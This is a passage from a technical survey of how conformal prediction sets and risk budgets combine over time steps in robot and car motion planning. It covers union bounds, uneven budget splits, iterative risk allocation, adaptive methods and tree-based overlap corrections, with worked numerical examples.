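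The 100 test runs also came from the same recordings as the calibration data. The pedestrians had random starting points, goals and speeds, and presumably did not react to the car, so the experiment does not test the assumption that the car does not affect their behaviour.

### Planners that followed

Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, allow a different miss rate at each step. If step t has miss rate α(t), the union bound for the run is α(1) + … + α(T). Their planner searches a grid for a fast route and gives each place a confidence at each moment, equal to the share of calibration runs in which the largest forecast error was smaller than the distance from that place to the nearest predicted obstacle. The search can add a penalty of −log c for a step with confidence c. When c is close to 1, this penalty nearly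 equals the miss rate 1 − c (0.01005 against 0.01 for c = 0.99), so the search comes close to minimising the union bound.

Their theorem assumes that every step has the coverage the planner chose for it. The ordinary conformal guarantee does not ensure this if the planner chooses after seeing the scene. Suppose half of all scenes are crowded. A disc with a nominal coverage of 90% contains the truth in 80% of crowded scenes and in all open ones, and a 99% disc does so in 98% and 100%. Both have the right coverage on average. Now suppose the planner uses the 90% disc in crowded scenes, because the larger one leaves no room, and the 99% disc elsewhere. Its nominal miss rate averages 5.5%, but it actually misses in 20% of crowded scenes and no open ones, which is 10% overall.

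The union bound still holds here, but the miss rates being added are too low. A schedule of miss rates that depends only on the step number avoids this problem. The coverage level at each step also has to be high. Liang and colleagues illustrate their planner with 95% discs, whose miss rates add up to 1 after 20 steps.

Other recent planners divide the miss budget δ over the forecasts in a single plan. In *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments*, Yang, Lee and Han (2025) divide δ by the number of look-ahead steps and by the number of obstacles. Their simulations use 30 steps, 40 obstacles and δ = 5%, so each of the 1,200 prediction discs would get a miss rate of one in 24,000. The resulting guarantee covers all the discs in one planning cycle, but not the whole run. Runs in which the robot reached its goal took about 170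 cycles, and adding 5% for each cycle gives about 8.5, which is too large to bound a probability usefully.

The one-step argument of Lindemann and colleagues gives a tighter bound from the same discs. Each cycle relies only on the next-step discs of the 40 obstacles, which have a combined miss rate of 40/24,000, or one in 600. Over 170 cycles, that adds up to 28%, which is a weak but informative bound. It holds only if the robot finds a permissible plan in every cycle and each disc has the divided miss rate of 1/24,000. Yang, Lee and Han give 5% as the failure rate in their experiments but don't state how they divided it.

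Their planner also has limited time for forecasting, and when time runs out it skips the obstacles that appear least dangerous. A skipped obstacle has no disc and adds nothing to the sum of miss rates, but the robot can still hit it. Using only the slower and more accurate of two predictors, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 97.4% of 500 runs with 60 milliseconds for forecasting, and in 71% with 30 milliseconds.

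Vu and Nguyen mention splitting the miss rate over look-ahead steps but do not do so, because it requires larger discs. Their miss rate of 10% for each of 25 look-ahead steps adds up to 2.5, and a bound above 1 guarantees nothing about the whole horizon. The discs still prevented collisions in 30 random scenes, where the planner collided in seven runs without them and in none with them. In a longer test, the robot circled a closed path for 90 seconds among three roaming obstacles. It collided three times without the discs and once with them. Vu and Nguyen attribute the remaining collision to the guarantee holding only per step and per obstacle, since a long run has more chances for a miss.

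### Calibrating on frames or on runs

Lindemann and colleagues treat each recorded run as one case. Frames from the same run resemble each other, and the rank formula does not account for this, so treating every frame as a case would overstate how much data a team has.

In an extreme example, a team calibrates on two 30-second recordings, each of a different pedestrian. At 20 frames per second, the frame rate of the CARLA simulation, they contain 1,200 frames. The team wants a total miss rate of at most 5% over a run of 60 planning steps, so it allows each step a miss rate of one in 1,200. With 1,200 calibration errors, the formula returns the largest one, so the calibration seems to work. But suppose the forecast error depends only on who is crossing and stays constant during the run. The pedestrian in a new run is the least predictable of the three with probability 1/3, and the discs then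 miss her at every step, so the failure rate is 33% instead of the promised 5%.

Vu and Nguyen drew 20 random moments from each of 200 simulated runs, for a total of 4,000 calibration cases. They note that cases from the same run are correlated, so exchangeability holds only approximately. This did little harm at a miss rate of 10%, where coverage on separate test data was between 89.3% and 91.0% for every look-ahead time. The correlation matters more at small miss rates, because the formula can be used for rates down to 0.025% with 4,000 cases but only down to 0.5% with 200 independent runs.

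One valid way to calibrate on frames is to draw one frame at random from each of the n recorded runs and compute a single radius from the n errors. A random frame from a new run is exchangeable with these frames, so it misses with probability at most α. This probability is the average of the miss rates over the T steps, so the miss rates sum to at most Tα. With α = δ/T, the union bound again gives δ.

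Under this method, some steps may have a miss rate well above δ/T, as long as the rates for all T steps sum to at most δ. With it, the CARLA team could have used a single radius per look-ahead time instead of many and kept the guarantee. The method does not reduce the data needed, because each run still supplies only one case.

### When the car changes the pedestrians

All of these calibrations require that the car's movements not change how pedestrians behave. If they do, a new controller changes the behaviour that the discs have to cover. Recalibrating under the new controller changes the discs and therefore how the car drives, which may change the pedestrians' behaviour again.

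How much this adds to the bound depends on how strongly the pedestrian reacts. Imagine two copies of her, one facing the controller from the recordings and the other facing the new one. Suppose that, as long as the two copies have the same past, the probability that their next moves differ is at most η. By the union bound, the copies differ at some point in a run of T steps with probability at most Tη. If they never differ, the new run is one that could have occurred under the old controller. Therefore

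P(at least one miss under the new controller) ≤ δ + Tη.

The gap grows with every step, as the miss rates do. If the new controller changes her next move only once in 1,000 steps, the gap reaches 6% over a 60-step run, which is more than the whole miss budget of 5%. The calculation also has to compare whole runs rather than add up the increase at each step. At step t, the copies may have diverged at any earlier step, so the miss rate of that step alone can rise by tη. Adding these increases over 60 steps gives 1,830 × 0.1%, or 183%, which is useless as a bound.

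We cannot estimate η from recordings made under the old controller, because η describes how people react to the new one. Lindemann and colleagues suggest a robust form of conformal prediction, which makes the discs large enough to maintain coverage for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution, but the designer has to justify that distance.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, derive the allowance by analysing how strongly a change of controller affects other agents' paths. In each round, they calibrate on data collected under the current controller, compute how far an updated controller could shift the other agents' behaviour, and adjust the conformal result accordingly. They then collect new data under the updated controller. Within a round, the plan is fixed at the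 start. They also give conditions under which the controller and the conformal results converge over the rounds, and test the method on a simulated car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter.

For example, suppose a change of controller can alter a pedestrian's walking speed by at most 0.02 metres per second. With steps of half a second, her position can then shift by up to one centimetre per step. The forecast made at the start does not change, so its error at step t grows by at most t centimetres. Enlarging the radius of the disc for step t by t centimetres restores its miss rate, and the sum over the run is again δ. By step 60, the radius is 60 centimetres larger. The gap still accumulates over time, but it enlarges the discs instead of adding to the miss probability. Small controller updates keep the extra radius small but require more rounds of data collection.

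### Why adaptive methods do not bound a run

Another response to shifting behaviour is to adjust the discs during the run. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal methods for this in 2021, and Liang and colleagues use a version of them in their local navigation planner. After each step, the planner checks whether its last set missed. It multiplies the scale of the next set by exp(κ(1 − α)) after a miss and by exp(−κα) after a hit, where α is the target miss rate and κ sets the speed of adjustment.

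With α = 5% and κ = 0.1, a miss enlarges the next set by about 10% and a hit shrinks it by 0.5%, so nineteen hits undo the effect of one miss. Liang and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on how the miss rate responds to the scale, the share of steps with a miss approaches α, up to an error of order κ plus 1/√T. Their proof does not assume that the new run resembles any earlier data.

This guarantee covers the average over a long run, and the method achieves it by allowing misses. After 60 steps without a miss, the sets in the example have shrunk by 26%, and they keep shrinking until one misses or the scale reaches its lower limit. At a target of 5%, a run of 60 steps has about three misses if the method works as intended, and a single miss can be enough to cause a collision.

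Lowering the target to δ/T does not help much. An average miss rate of at most δ/T would be enough for the union bound, as with the random frames. But for 60 steps and δ = 5%, that rate is 0.083%, while the theorem's error is on the order of 1/√60, or 13%. Over 60 steps, an error of that size amounts to about eight misses, so the theorem does not bound the probability of a run without a miss.

Liang and colleagues switch to the adaptive method only if a statistical test at the start of a run finds a significant difference between a batch of new forecast errors and the calibration errors. After the switch, the guarantee covers an average miss rate rather than the whole run. Even if the test finds no difference, the data may not be exchangeable, because a short batch can fail to reveal a small shift and cannot reveal one that occurs later in the run. The experimental evidence is a single illustrated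 scene with three obstacles, in which the adaptive planner reached its goal and a non-adaptive planner collided.

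## Dividing the budget unevenly

The Bonferroni split gives every prediction set the same miss rate, but the union bound depends only on the sum of the miss rates, α. With two modules, miss rates of 5% and 5%, 2% and 8%, or 9.9% and 0.1% all give a bound of 10%. The designer can therefore choose the split that keeps the most important sets small.

### The best split

Let wᵢ(αᵢ) be the width of the i-th set at miss rate αᵢ, and let cᵢ be a weight for how much each unit of that width costs the system. The designer wants to minimise

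c₁w₁(α₁) + … + c_K w_K(α_K), subject to α₁ + … + α_K = α.

Suppose that moving a little risk from one set to another shrinks the second by more than it enlarges the first, counting both with their weights. Then the designer should move it. At the best split no such move helps, so the last unit of risk buys the same reduction in weighted width everywhere:

−cᵢ wᵢ′(αᵢ) = λ, with the same λ for every set.

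If the width is the threshold, the slope wᵢ′(αᵢ) is −1/fᵢ(qᵢ), where fᵢ(qᵢ) is the density of the nonconformity scores at the threshold. Where scores are sparse, a small increase in αᵢ reduces the width a lot. A split that satisfies the condition minimizes the width if the score density keeps falling beyond the thresholds, as it usually does for errors. If the errors have a second cluster far out, several splits may satisfy the condition, and the designer has to compare them.

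Suppose two modules have exponentially distributed scores with scales 1 and 4. A score with scale s exceeds q with probability exp(−q/s), so module i has miss rate αᵢ when its threshold is sᵢ ln(1/αᵢ). Splitting a total miss rate of 0.1 equally gives each module 0.05, so the thresholds are about 3.0 and 12.0.

| Miss rates | First width | Second width | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 3.00 | 11.98 | 14.98 |
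| 0.02 and 0.08 | 3.91 | 10.10 | 14.01 |
| 0.08 and 0.02 | 2.53 | 15.65 | 18.17 |

For exponential scores, the slope is −sᵢ/αᵢ. Under the equal split, moving 0.001 of risk to the second module shrinks its set by about 0.08 and enlarges the first by about 0.02. With miss rates of 0.02 and 0.08, both changes are about 0.05, so that split is optimal. When the widths have weights cᵢ, the best miss rates are proportional to cᵢsᵢ. The equal split would be best if the first width had four times the weight of the second. In a merged chain, where the forecast disc has radius q₂ + L × q₁, the weight on the tracker's radius is the sensitivity L.

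The best split saves 0.96, or about 6%, in this example. With exponential scores, the saving stays at 0.96 for any total, because dividing the total by ten adds 5 × ln 10 to both sums. The relative saving therefore shrinks as the budget tightens, falling to 2.5% for a total of 0.001. The saving can be just as small over time steps. Suppose a car fixes its plan at the start of a 60-step run, and the scale of its exponential forecast errors grows in proportion to the look-ahead time. The best split gives the last step 60 times the miss rate of the first, yet it reduces the total width by less than 3% when the budget is 5%. It would also give the first step a miss rate of one in 36,600, which requires more than 36,000 calibration runs. The saving is even smaller for a replanning car, since all its discs are for forecasts half a second ahead and have similar sizes.

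Gains can be larger when a few sets limit what the system can do, which makes the weights very unequal. Control engineers studied this case before conformal prediction became common in their field.

### Iterative risk allocation

A chance constraint limits the probability that a system breaks a rule, such as staying on the road. A joint chance constraint limits the probability of breaking any rule at any step, which is hard to compute because it involves an integral over many dimensions. In 2006, Lars Blackmore and colleagues used Boole's inequality to replace the joint constraint with separate ones, splitting the allowed risk equally among them. In 2008, Ono and Williams let the split vary in *An Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems with Constraints* and tested the idea on depth planning for an underwater vehicle. Their *Iterative Risk Allocation*, from the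 same year, developed the theory further for linear systems with Gaussian noise.

In that setting, each constraint is a boundary that the system should not cross at a given step. If a constraint has a risk of δ, the planned position must stay inside the boundary by a number of standard deviations that depends on δ, such as 1.64 for a risk of 5% and 2.81 for 0.25%.

1. Divide the total risk equally among the constraints.
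2. Find the cheapest plan that keeps all the resulting margins.
3. Sort the constraints into active ones, where the plan runs right up to the margin, and inactive ones, where it has room to spare. Stop if all or none are active.
4. For each inactive constraint, compute the probability that the current plan crosses the boundary, and lower the constraint's risk part of the way towards that value.
5. Share the freed risk equally among the active constraints, which reduces their margins.
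6. Return to step 2, and stop when the cost no longer improves.

*Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ayton and Levine, 2016), a set of course notes, illustrates uneven allocation with a racing car whose driver accepts a 0.1% chance of leaving the track. Splitting that risk equally forces the car to keep a wide margin everywhere. Reallocation moves most of the risk to the inside of the corner, where cutting closer saves time, and takes it from stretches where the car would not go near the edge anyway.

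The cost can't rise from one round to the next. The previous plan stays permissible, because step 4 leaves every inactive constraint more risk than that plan uses and step 5 only loosens the active ones. Ono and Williams also prove that choosing the split is a convex problem if the cost is convex and the total risk is at most 50%, so a split that no small change can improve is the best one. Their algorithm may still stop before reaching the best split, for example when every constraint is active but extra risk would lower the cost more at some than at others.

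A test of iterative risk allocation used 237 random problems with ten steps, two boundaries per step and a total risk of 5%. The average cost was 0.091, against 0.350 for an older method with a much more conservative bound. A sampling method reached 0.096 but took 212 seconds per problem, compared with 0.33 seconds for iterative risk allocation. The plans from iterative risk allocation crossed a boundary in 3.8% of simulated runs, within the 5% allowed. The published averages don't include the equal split, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from reallocating risk.

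Later work applied risk allocation to other problems. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) optimises the split for controllers that also steer the spread of the system's state, where several earlier methods had kept the split constant. *Stochastic model predictive control with joint chance constraints* drops the Gaussian assumption and uses only the mean and variance of the noise, through the Cantelli–Chebyshev inequality. This inequality allows for much heavier tails and so requires larger margins, almost 10 standard deviations at a risk of 1%, compared with 2.33 for Gaussian noise. The shape of the tail also changes the best split, so with these margins and scales of 1 and 4, the best miss rates are in a ratio of about 1 to 2.6 instead of 1 to 4.

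Iterative risk allocation does not carry over directly to conformal sets. Ono and Williams assume a known noise distribution, so the planner can compute the risk of any plan in its current situation. A conformal miss rate is an average over situations, and it no longer holds if the planner picks the rates after seeing the scene, as in the earlier example of crowded and open scenes. The designer can still run the algorithm offline on recorded situations to choose one split, then calibrate the sets with that split.

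### Three splits over four steps

Calafiore tested how much the split matters for conformal sets. He simulated a slightly nonlinear system with random noise and forecast its output four steps ahead with a linear model. He calibrated on 120 independent forecasts, using the absolute error at each step as the score. He then compared three ways of dividing a total risk of 22% over the steps, using the additive rule for guarantees that hold with a stated confidence. The confidence was about 93% for the two uneven splits and 91% for the equal one.

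He then used the margins in a small planning problem. The output starts at 0.1 and must stay below 0.7. The planner applies the largest constant input that keeps every forecast at least one margin below the limit. The risk and planning figures are averages over 1,000 calibration sets.

| Risk limits for steps 1 to 4 | Chance of any miss | Input allowed | Chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
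| 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% | 6.2% | 0.349 | 1.7% |
| 5.5% at every step | 6.1% | 0.333 | 1.2% |
| 7%, 6%, 5%, 4% | 6.3% | 0.237 | 0.25% |

The chance of any miss is nearly the same in all three cases because each split leaves six calibration errors above the thresholds in total. A threshold with r calibration errors above it has an average miss rate of (r + 1)/121. Over four steps, the average rates add up to 10/121, or 8.3%, however the six errors are divided among the steps. The 22% figure is much higher mainly because it has to hold for nearly every calibration set, and each set has only 120 cases.

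The forecast output rises at each step, so the last step usually limits the input. The third split ignores no errors at that step, so its margin there is the largest of the 120 errors. Moving risk to the last step allowed an input 47% larger but made exceeding the limit seven times as likely. The union bound gives both splits the same nominal risk, because it counts a harmless miss at the first step the same as a dangerous one at the fourth. If a designer wants the largest possible input, the risk given to the early steps helps little, and iterative risk allocation would move much of it to the last step. A designer who mainly cares about safety might prefer the third split.

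Calafiore also calibrated one threshold for the largest error over all four steps, with the same total risk. Its margins were slightly narrower overall than those from separate thresholds, but they were equal at every step. Weights inside a joint score can make them differ between steps. He gives no figures for this comparison, which covers only one example.

### Tuning the split on data

In most systems the score distributions are unknown, so the team has to find a good split by trial. *TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) did this for question answering, where a retriever looks up passages and a language model answers from them. It calibrates the retriever to return a set of passages that includes the relevant one, and the language model to return a set of answers that includes a correct one when it has the relevant passage. The final set merges the answers for all retrieved passages, and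 its miss rate is at most the sum of the retriever's and the language model's miss rates.

The language model can word one answer in many ways, so TRAQ draws 30 answers per passage and groups those with the same meaning. Each group's share of the 30 answers serves as the model's confidence in that answer. The size of the final set is the number of groups.

The number of answers is at most the number of passages times the largest number of answers per passage. To minimise this product, the risk budget should be split so that a little more risk would shrink either factor by the same percentage. But answers from different passages overlap, which makes the true size of the answer set hard to predict. Li and colleagues therefore search for the split with Bayesian optimisation, which tries a split, measures the average set size, and uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next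 split.

The next table gives the average number of distinct answers with GPT-3.5, first for the tuned split and then for the untuned one.

| Question set | 50% coverage | 80% coverage | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 2.5 / 2.4 | 4.4 / 5.0 | 8.9 / 10.3 |
| Natural Questions | 3.0 / 3.2 | 6.1 / 6.4 | 10.3 / 12.2 |
| TriviaQA | 2.0 / 2.0 | 3.7 / 3.8 | 5.9 / 5.8 |
| SQuAD | 3.6 / 3.5 | 6.2 / 8.2 | 12.6 / 14.1 |

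Tuning hardly matters at 50% coverage. The headline 16.2% average reduction in set size is for 80% and 90% coverage and combines two language models and two kinds of guarantee. At those two levels, the ordinary conformal sets in the table shrink by about 10% on average, while the PAC sets for the same model, which are larger to begin with, shrink by about 17%. Coverage stayed at or above the target on average. The test included only questions for which the retriever found the relevant passage among its top 20 and the language model produced a correct answer among its 30 samples. On unfiltered questions, a larger set can't help when the system never generates a correct answer.

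### Why tuning needs its own data

The ranking argument behind each set's guarantee applies only if the team chose the miss rate without looking at the calibration scores. If the team tries several splits of the budget on the calibration data and keeps the one with the smallest sets, it favours splits whose thresholds are too low by chance.

For example, suppose two modules have independent scores from the same exponential distribution, and the team has 99 calibration cases. It compares giving the first module 9% and the second 1% with the reverse, and keeps the narrower option. The two splits are equally good. The threshold for 1% is the largest of the 99 scores, which varies a lot between calibration sets, so the narrower option tends to give the 1% to the module whose largest score happens to be low. After this choice, that module misses 1.47% of the time on average, while the other still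 misses 9%, so the sum is 10.5% instead of 10%. The chance of at least one miss is 10.3%, slightly above the guaranteed limit even though the modules err independently.

The standard remedy is to tune the budget split on separate data, fix it, and then compute new thresholds from cases not used for tuning. The split then doesn't depend on the calibration data, so the ranking argument applies again. TRAQ uses 300 questions for tuning, 300 for calibration and 400 for testing.

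Tuning the split on separate data leaves fewer cases for calibration. With 600 calibration cases, the smallest usable miss rate is 1/601, but with 300 it is 1/301. This matters most in long runs, where every step already needs a tiny miss rate. A team can save cases by tuning on the modules' training data, since a poor split makes the prediction sets larger but doesn't invalidate them. A team that uses PAC guarantees can also keep all its data for calibration and require every candidate threshold to meet its limit at once. With ten candidate splits for two modules, that means 20 thresholds, each with one-twentieth of the permitted probability that the guarantee fails. The guarantee then holds whichever split the team picks.

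### The case for an equal split

Zhenpeng Li proves that the equal split is best in a different sense. The result needs the stricter condition described earlier for multiplying coverages, which limits each step's miss rate given that no earlier step has missed. For two steps with miss rates a and b, the guaranteed coverage is then

(1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − (a + b) + ab.

With a + b fixed, the product is largest when a = b, and a similar argument works for any number of steps.

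However, the equal split's advantage is tiny. For a total budget of 10%, it guarantees 90.25% coverage, compared with 90.16% for a split of 2% and 8%. In the exponential example, that uneven split made the sets 6% narrower. Ordinary conformal calibration also doesn't ensure the stricter condition, and Li does not check it in the experiments. Li acknowledges that all splits give the same guarantee under the plain union bound, and that an uneven one may work better when one step is much harder than the other.

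The experiments used the two-step intrusion detector described earlier. With a total miscoverage budget of 5%, the sets from both steps covered the truth in 96.7% of cases when the budget was split equally, 96.1% when the first step was allotted 3.5% and the second 1.5%, and 95.9% when those shares were reversed. With a budget of 10%, coverage was 92.3% both for the equal split and for the split that gave the first step more, and half a percentage point lower for the split that gave the second step more.

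Some of the difference at 5% may come from rounding. One of the two datasets had only 150 calibration cases, and the rank formula gives average miss rates that sum to 4.0% for the equal split and 4.6% for the uneven ones. At a total of 10%, the sums are the same for all three splits. The sets in this experiment also nearly always held one label or none, so an uneven split could do little to shrink them.

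## How far the sum exceeds the true risk

However a designer divides the budget, the union bound only limits the share of runs that contain a miss. The true share can be far lower, and an exact identity shows by how much. Let N again be the number of misses in a run with K prediction sets, and let p₁, …, p_K be the true miss probabilities of those sets. Runs without a miss add nothing to the average of N, so

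p₁ + … + p_K = E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) × E[N | N ≥ 1].

The last factor is the average number of misses in the runs that have any, or the cluster size for short. Dividing both sides by P(N ≥ 1) gives

(p₁ + … + p_K) / P(at least one miss) = cluster size.

The cluster size is between 1 and K. The sum equals the true risk if no run has more than one miss, and it is K times the true risk if every run with a miss misses at every step.

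### Twenty steps at 0.0025

Suppose a run has 20 steps and the set at each step misses with probability exactly 0.0025, so the sum is 0.05. On average, 10,000 runs contain 500 misses, regardless of how the steps depend on one another. The dependence affects only how many runs those misses are spread across.

| How the misses fall | Runs with a miss, out of 10,000 | Cluster size | Chance of any miss |
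|---|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same run | 500 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Independently | 488 | 1.02 | 0.0488 |
| In groups of five | 100 | 5 | 0.01 |
| All 20 together | 25 | 20 | 0.0025 |

If misses are independent, the true risk is 1 − 0.9975²⁰, which is almost as high as the sum because rare events seldom coincide by chance. The gap is large only when misses fall in the same runs far more often than they would by chance. This is likely across time steps, since a pedestrian who walks unlike anyone in the calibration data will probably keep doing so for several steps.

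### Slack in each step's own rate

The identity uses the true miss probabilities, but the designer knows only their limits α₁, …, α_K. If a set misses less often than its limit allows, the bound has slack that has nothing to do with clustering. The total gap is the product of the two effects:

The union bound adds the nominal miscoverage levels α₁, …, α_K of the K conformal prediction sets. The ratio of this sum to the true probability of at least one miss is (α₁ + … + α_K) / P(at least one miss) = [(α₁ + … + α_K) / (p₁ + … + p_K)] × cluster size, where pₖ is the actual miss probability of set k and cluster size is the expected number of misses given that at least one occurs.

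Rounding can produce some of this slack. With 399 calibration cases and a limit of 0.0025, the rank formula uses the largest score, and the average miss rate is 1/400, exactly the limit. With 500 cases it still uses the largest score, so the average rate falls to 1/501 and the 20 rates add up to about 0.04 instead of 0.05. In the crowd simulation of Lindemann and colleagues, 0.4% of test runs had a miss, although 5% were allowed. Rounding left almost no slack there, which suggests that the gap came from misses clustering in the same runs.

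For collisions, the slack in each step's own rate can be much larger, because a planner comes close to its limit only when a pedestrian is nearby. *Scenario-based motion planning with bounded probability of collision* (de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with both kinds of slack, in which a simulated robot moved among eight pedestrians whose random movements followed a known distribution. Each plan covered 20 steps of 0.2 seconds and was allowed a 5% chance of collision. One planner divided this risk equally among the steps, allowing 0.0025 per step. A second also divided it among the pedestrians, allowing 0.0003125 per pedestrian at each step. A third limited the collision probability of the whole plan directly. The team estimated the true risk of each plan from 100,000 simulated futures.

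| What the planner limits | Highest risk at one step | Highest risk over a plan | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step and pedestrian | 0.0008 | 0.0019 | 18.4 s |
| Each step | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 19.2 s |
| The whole plan | 0.0073 | 0.0092 | 16.0 s |

The planner in the top row allowed a total risk of 0.05, but its riskiest plan had a collision probability of 0.0019, about 26 times lower. No step had a risk above 0.0008, so the true risks of the 20 steps add up to at most 0.016. The gap between the steps' allowed and true risks therefore accounts for a factor of at least 3, and clustering for at most about 8.

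The planner in the bottom row adds no probabilities, yet its highest risk was only a fifth of the limit. It draws 1,351 possible futures and looks for a plan that avoids a collision in all of them. The sample size allows for up to ten futures constraining the plan, but ten did so in only 2 of 33,564 planning rounds, so the method is usually more cautious than it needs to be. None of the three planners had a collision in 100 runs. Limiting the risk of the whole plan made the trip 13% shorter than in the top row.

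Risks from different pedestrians overlapped much less than risks from different time steps. When de Groot and colleagues allowed 0.0025 for each pedestrian without dividing by eight, the risk at a single step reached 0.0047. A robot passing between two people can hit either of them, but it rarely hits both at the same moment. Dividing the risk budget among objects may therefore be less conservative than dividing it among time steps.

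### Sampling the same run more finely

Since misses and collisions last for a while, the sum also depends on how often the designer checks for them. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Janson, Schmerling and Pavone, 2015) studies a robot that follows a planned path while random disturbances push it off course. A common way to estimate its risk is to add up the collision probabilities at a number of points along the path.

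The sum of a robot's collision probabilities at each point on its path grows without limit as the number of points increases, whatever the true risk. With Gaussian noise, the robot has some chance of being inside an obstacle at every point. If ε is the smallest of these chances, the sum over k points is at least kε, which tends to infinity. The product rule does not help, because its estimate is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, which tends to 1.

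In one published two-dimensional example with about 100 points, the true collision probability was 1.01%, while the sum gave 22.67% and the product rule 20.35%. A planner with a 5% limit would have rejected this path, although its true risk was about a fifth of the limit. The sum is the expected number of points inside an obstacle, so the ratio of 22 means that a simulated path that enters an obstacle does so at roughly 22 points on average. This is approximate because the published sum simplifies the shape of the obstacles and the true figure includes collisions between points.

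A more refined product rule, which conditions each point on the absence of a collision at the previous one, gave 2.04% in the same example. But it can also underestimate the risk. For a robot in three dimensions with momentum, it gave 0.59% when the true risk was 0.66%. The plain sum can't be lower than the chance of a collision at the chosen points if the probability at each point is right.

The same problem arises with prediction sets. Suppose a car forecasts each pedestrian's position half a second ahead as a disc, and each disc has a miss rate of one in 1,200. Suppose also that a miss lasts two seconds on average and that no run has two separate misses. Ignoring misses cut short by the end of the run, the figures for a 30-second run are as follows.

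| Replanning steps per second | Steps in the run | Sum of miss rates | Cluster size | Chance of any miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 5% | 4 | 1.25% |
| 10 | 300 | 25% | 20 | 1.25% |
| 20 | 600 | 50% | 40 | 1.25% |
| 50 | 1,500 | 125% | 100 | 1.25% |

The pedestrians, the forecasts and the discs are the same in every row, so the risk is too. But to keep the sum at 5%, a car that replans 20 times a second would need larger discs, with a miss rate of one in 12,000.

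Checking fewer points along a path lowers the sum, but Janson and colleagues point out that the path may pass very close to an obstacle between two widely spaced points. The sum then leaves out that risk and may fall below the true collision probability. In their setting, using more points represents the path more accurately but increases the error from adding the risks.

### Subtracting the overlaps

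A designer who knows how often pairs of sets miss together can remove some of the double counting. Draw each set as a dot, and connect the dots with lines so that a route leads from every dot to every other and the lines form no loop. This figure is a spanning tree, and with K dots it has K − 1 lines. Let qᵢⱼ be the probability that sets i and j both miss. Then

P(at least one miss) ≤ p₁ + … + p_K − (the sum of qᵢⱼ over the lines of the tree).

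*Tree Bounds for Sums of Bernoulli Random Variables* (2019) attributes this inequality to Hunter in 1976 and Worsley in 1982. As with the union bound, the proof relies on counting misses. If a run has N misses, with N at least 1, then at most N − 1 lines have a miss at both ends, because the tree has no loops. So N minus the number of such lines is at least 1 in any run with a miss, and it is 0 in a run without one. The average of this difference over all runs is the right-hand side of the inequality, which is therefore at least the probability of at least one miss.

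For time steps, a natural tree is the chain that connects each step to the next. Subtracting P(miss at both t − 1 and t) from P(miss at t) leaves the probability that a miss starts at step t. The corrected sum is therefore the average number of separate miss episodes per run, while the plain sum is the average number of missed steps. In the table of replanning rates, the chain gives 1.25% in every row. The chain's bound is looser if the error keeps crossing the edge of the disc, because each new exit counts as a new episode.

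For the 20 steps with miscoverage 0.0025 each, the chain bound is 0.05 − 19 × 0.0025 = 0.0025 when all misses coincide, which equals the true risk. When the misses are independent, the bound is 0.0499, barely below the sum of 0.05. When no two sets miss together, the chain bound subtracts nothing and the plain union bound is exact, as *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) notes.

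In *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, Patil and Tanaka (2021) applied the correction to a ground robot with Gaussian noise. They planned 100 paths through random obstacles and compared each bound with the collision rate in 100,000 simulations of each path.

| Estimate | Average error, in percentage points | Computing time per path |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, capped at 100% | 40.6 | 0.01 s |
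| Chain of consecutive steps | 10.3 | 0.18 s |
| Best spanning tree | 8.6 | 2.41 s |
| Simulation | (reference) | 46.83 s |

The chain removed three quarters of the error with little computation. The best tree improved on it only slightly and took 13 times as long, mainly because it needs the overlap of every pair of steps. Once the overlaps are known, the best tree is easy to find by linking pairs of steps from the largest overlap to the smallest, skipping any link that would close a loop. These paths were riskier than a real planner would accept, since only the planned positions had to be free of obstacles.

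Patil and Tanaka could compute the overlaps because they assumed a known noise distribution. A conformal guarantee limits how often each set misses but gives no information about overlaps, so a conformal designer has to estimate them from data. Underestimating them is safe, because subtracting less than the true overlap still leaves an upper bound.

### Why subtracting every pair fails

For two events, subtracting the overlap from the sum gives the exact risk: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). With three or more events, subtracting the overlap of every pair gives only a lower bound on the risk. A run with N misses contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs of misses, so this subtracts too much when N is 3 or more.

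| Misses in the run | Misses minus lines of the tree | Misses minus all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 to 4 | −2 |
| 20 | 1 to 20 | −170 |

An upper bound has to count every run with a miss as at least 1. Subtracting only the pairs in the tree always does this, but subtracting all pairs counts a run with three misses as 0 and a run with four as −2. If 20 steps each miss with probability 0.0025 and always miss together, subtracting all pairs gives 0.05 − 190 × 0.0025 = −0.425, while the true risk is 0.0025.

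Zhenpeng Li proves a condition for the result to reach zero when K steps have equal miss rates and equal correlations. With a total budget of 10% and a correlation of 0.30, this happens at eight steps. Treating the result as an upper bound would then imply that an eight-step chain never fails.

Adding back the overlaps of all triples turns the result into an upper bound again. In general, stopping after an odd number of such terms gives an upper bound, and stopping after an even number gives a lower bound. *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union* (Adler, Karp and Ross, 2025) describes this pattern and derives sharper bounds from the probabilities of the individual overlaps, whereas the older formulas use only their totals. Bounds that use triples need more data than bounds that use only pairs, because triple misses are rarer.

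### What pairs cannot settle

Knowing every miss rate and every pairwise overlap exactly is not enough to determine the risk that at least one of three or more sets misses. In Li's example, each of three sets misses in 50% of runs and each pair misses together in 27%. Two different patterns of misses fit these numbers.

| Misses in the run | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 4% |
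| Exactly one | 0% | 69% |
| Exactly two | 69% | 0% |
| All three | 4% | 27% |
| Chance of any miss | 73% | 96% |

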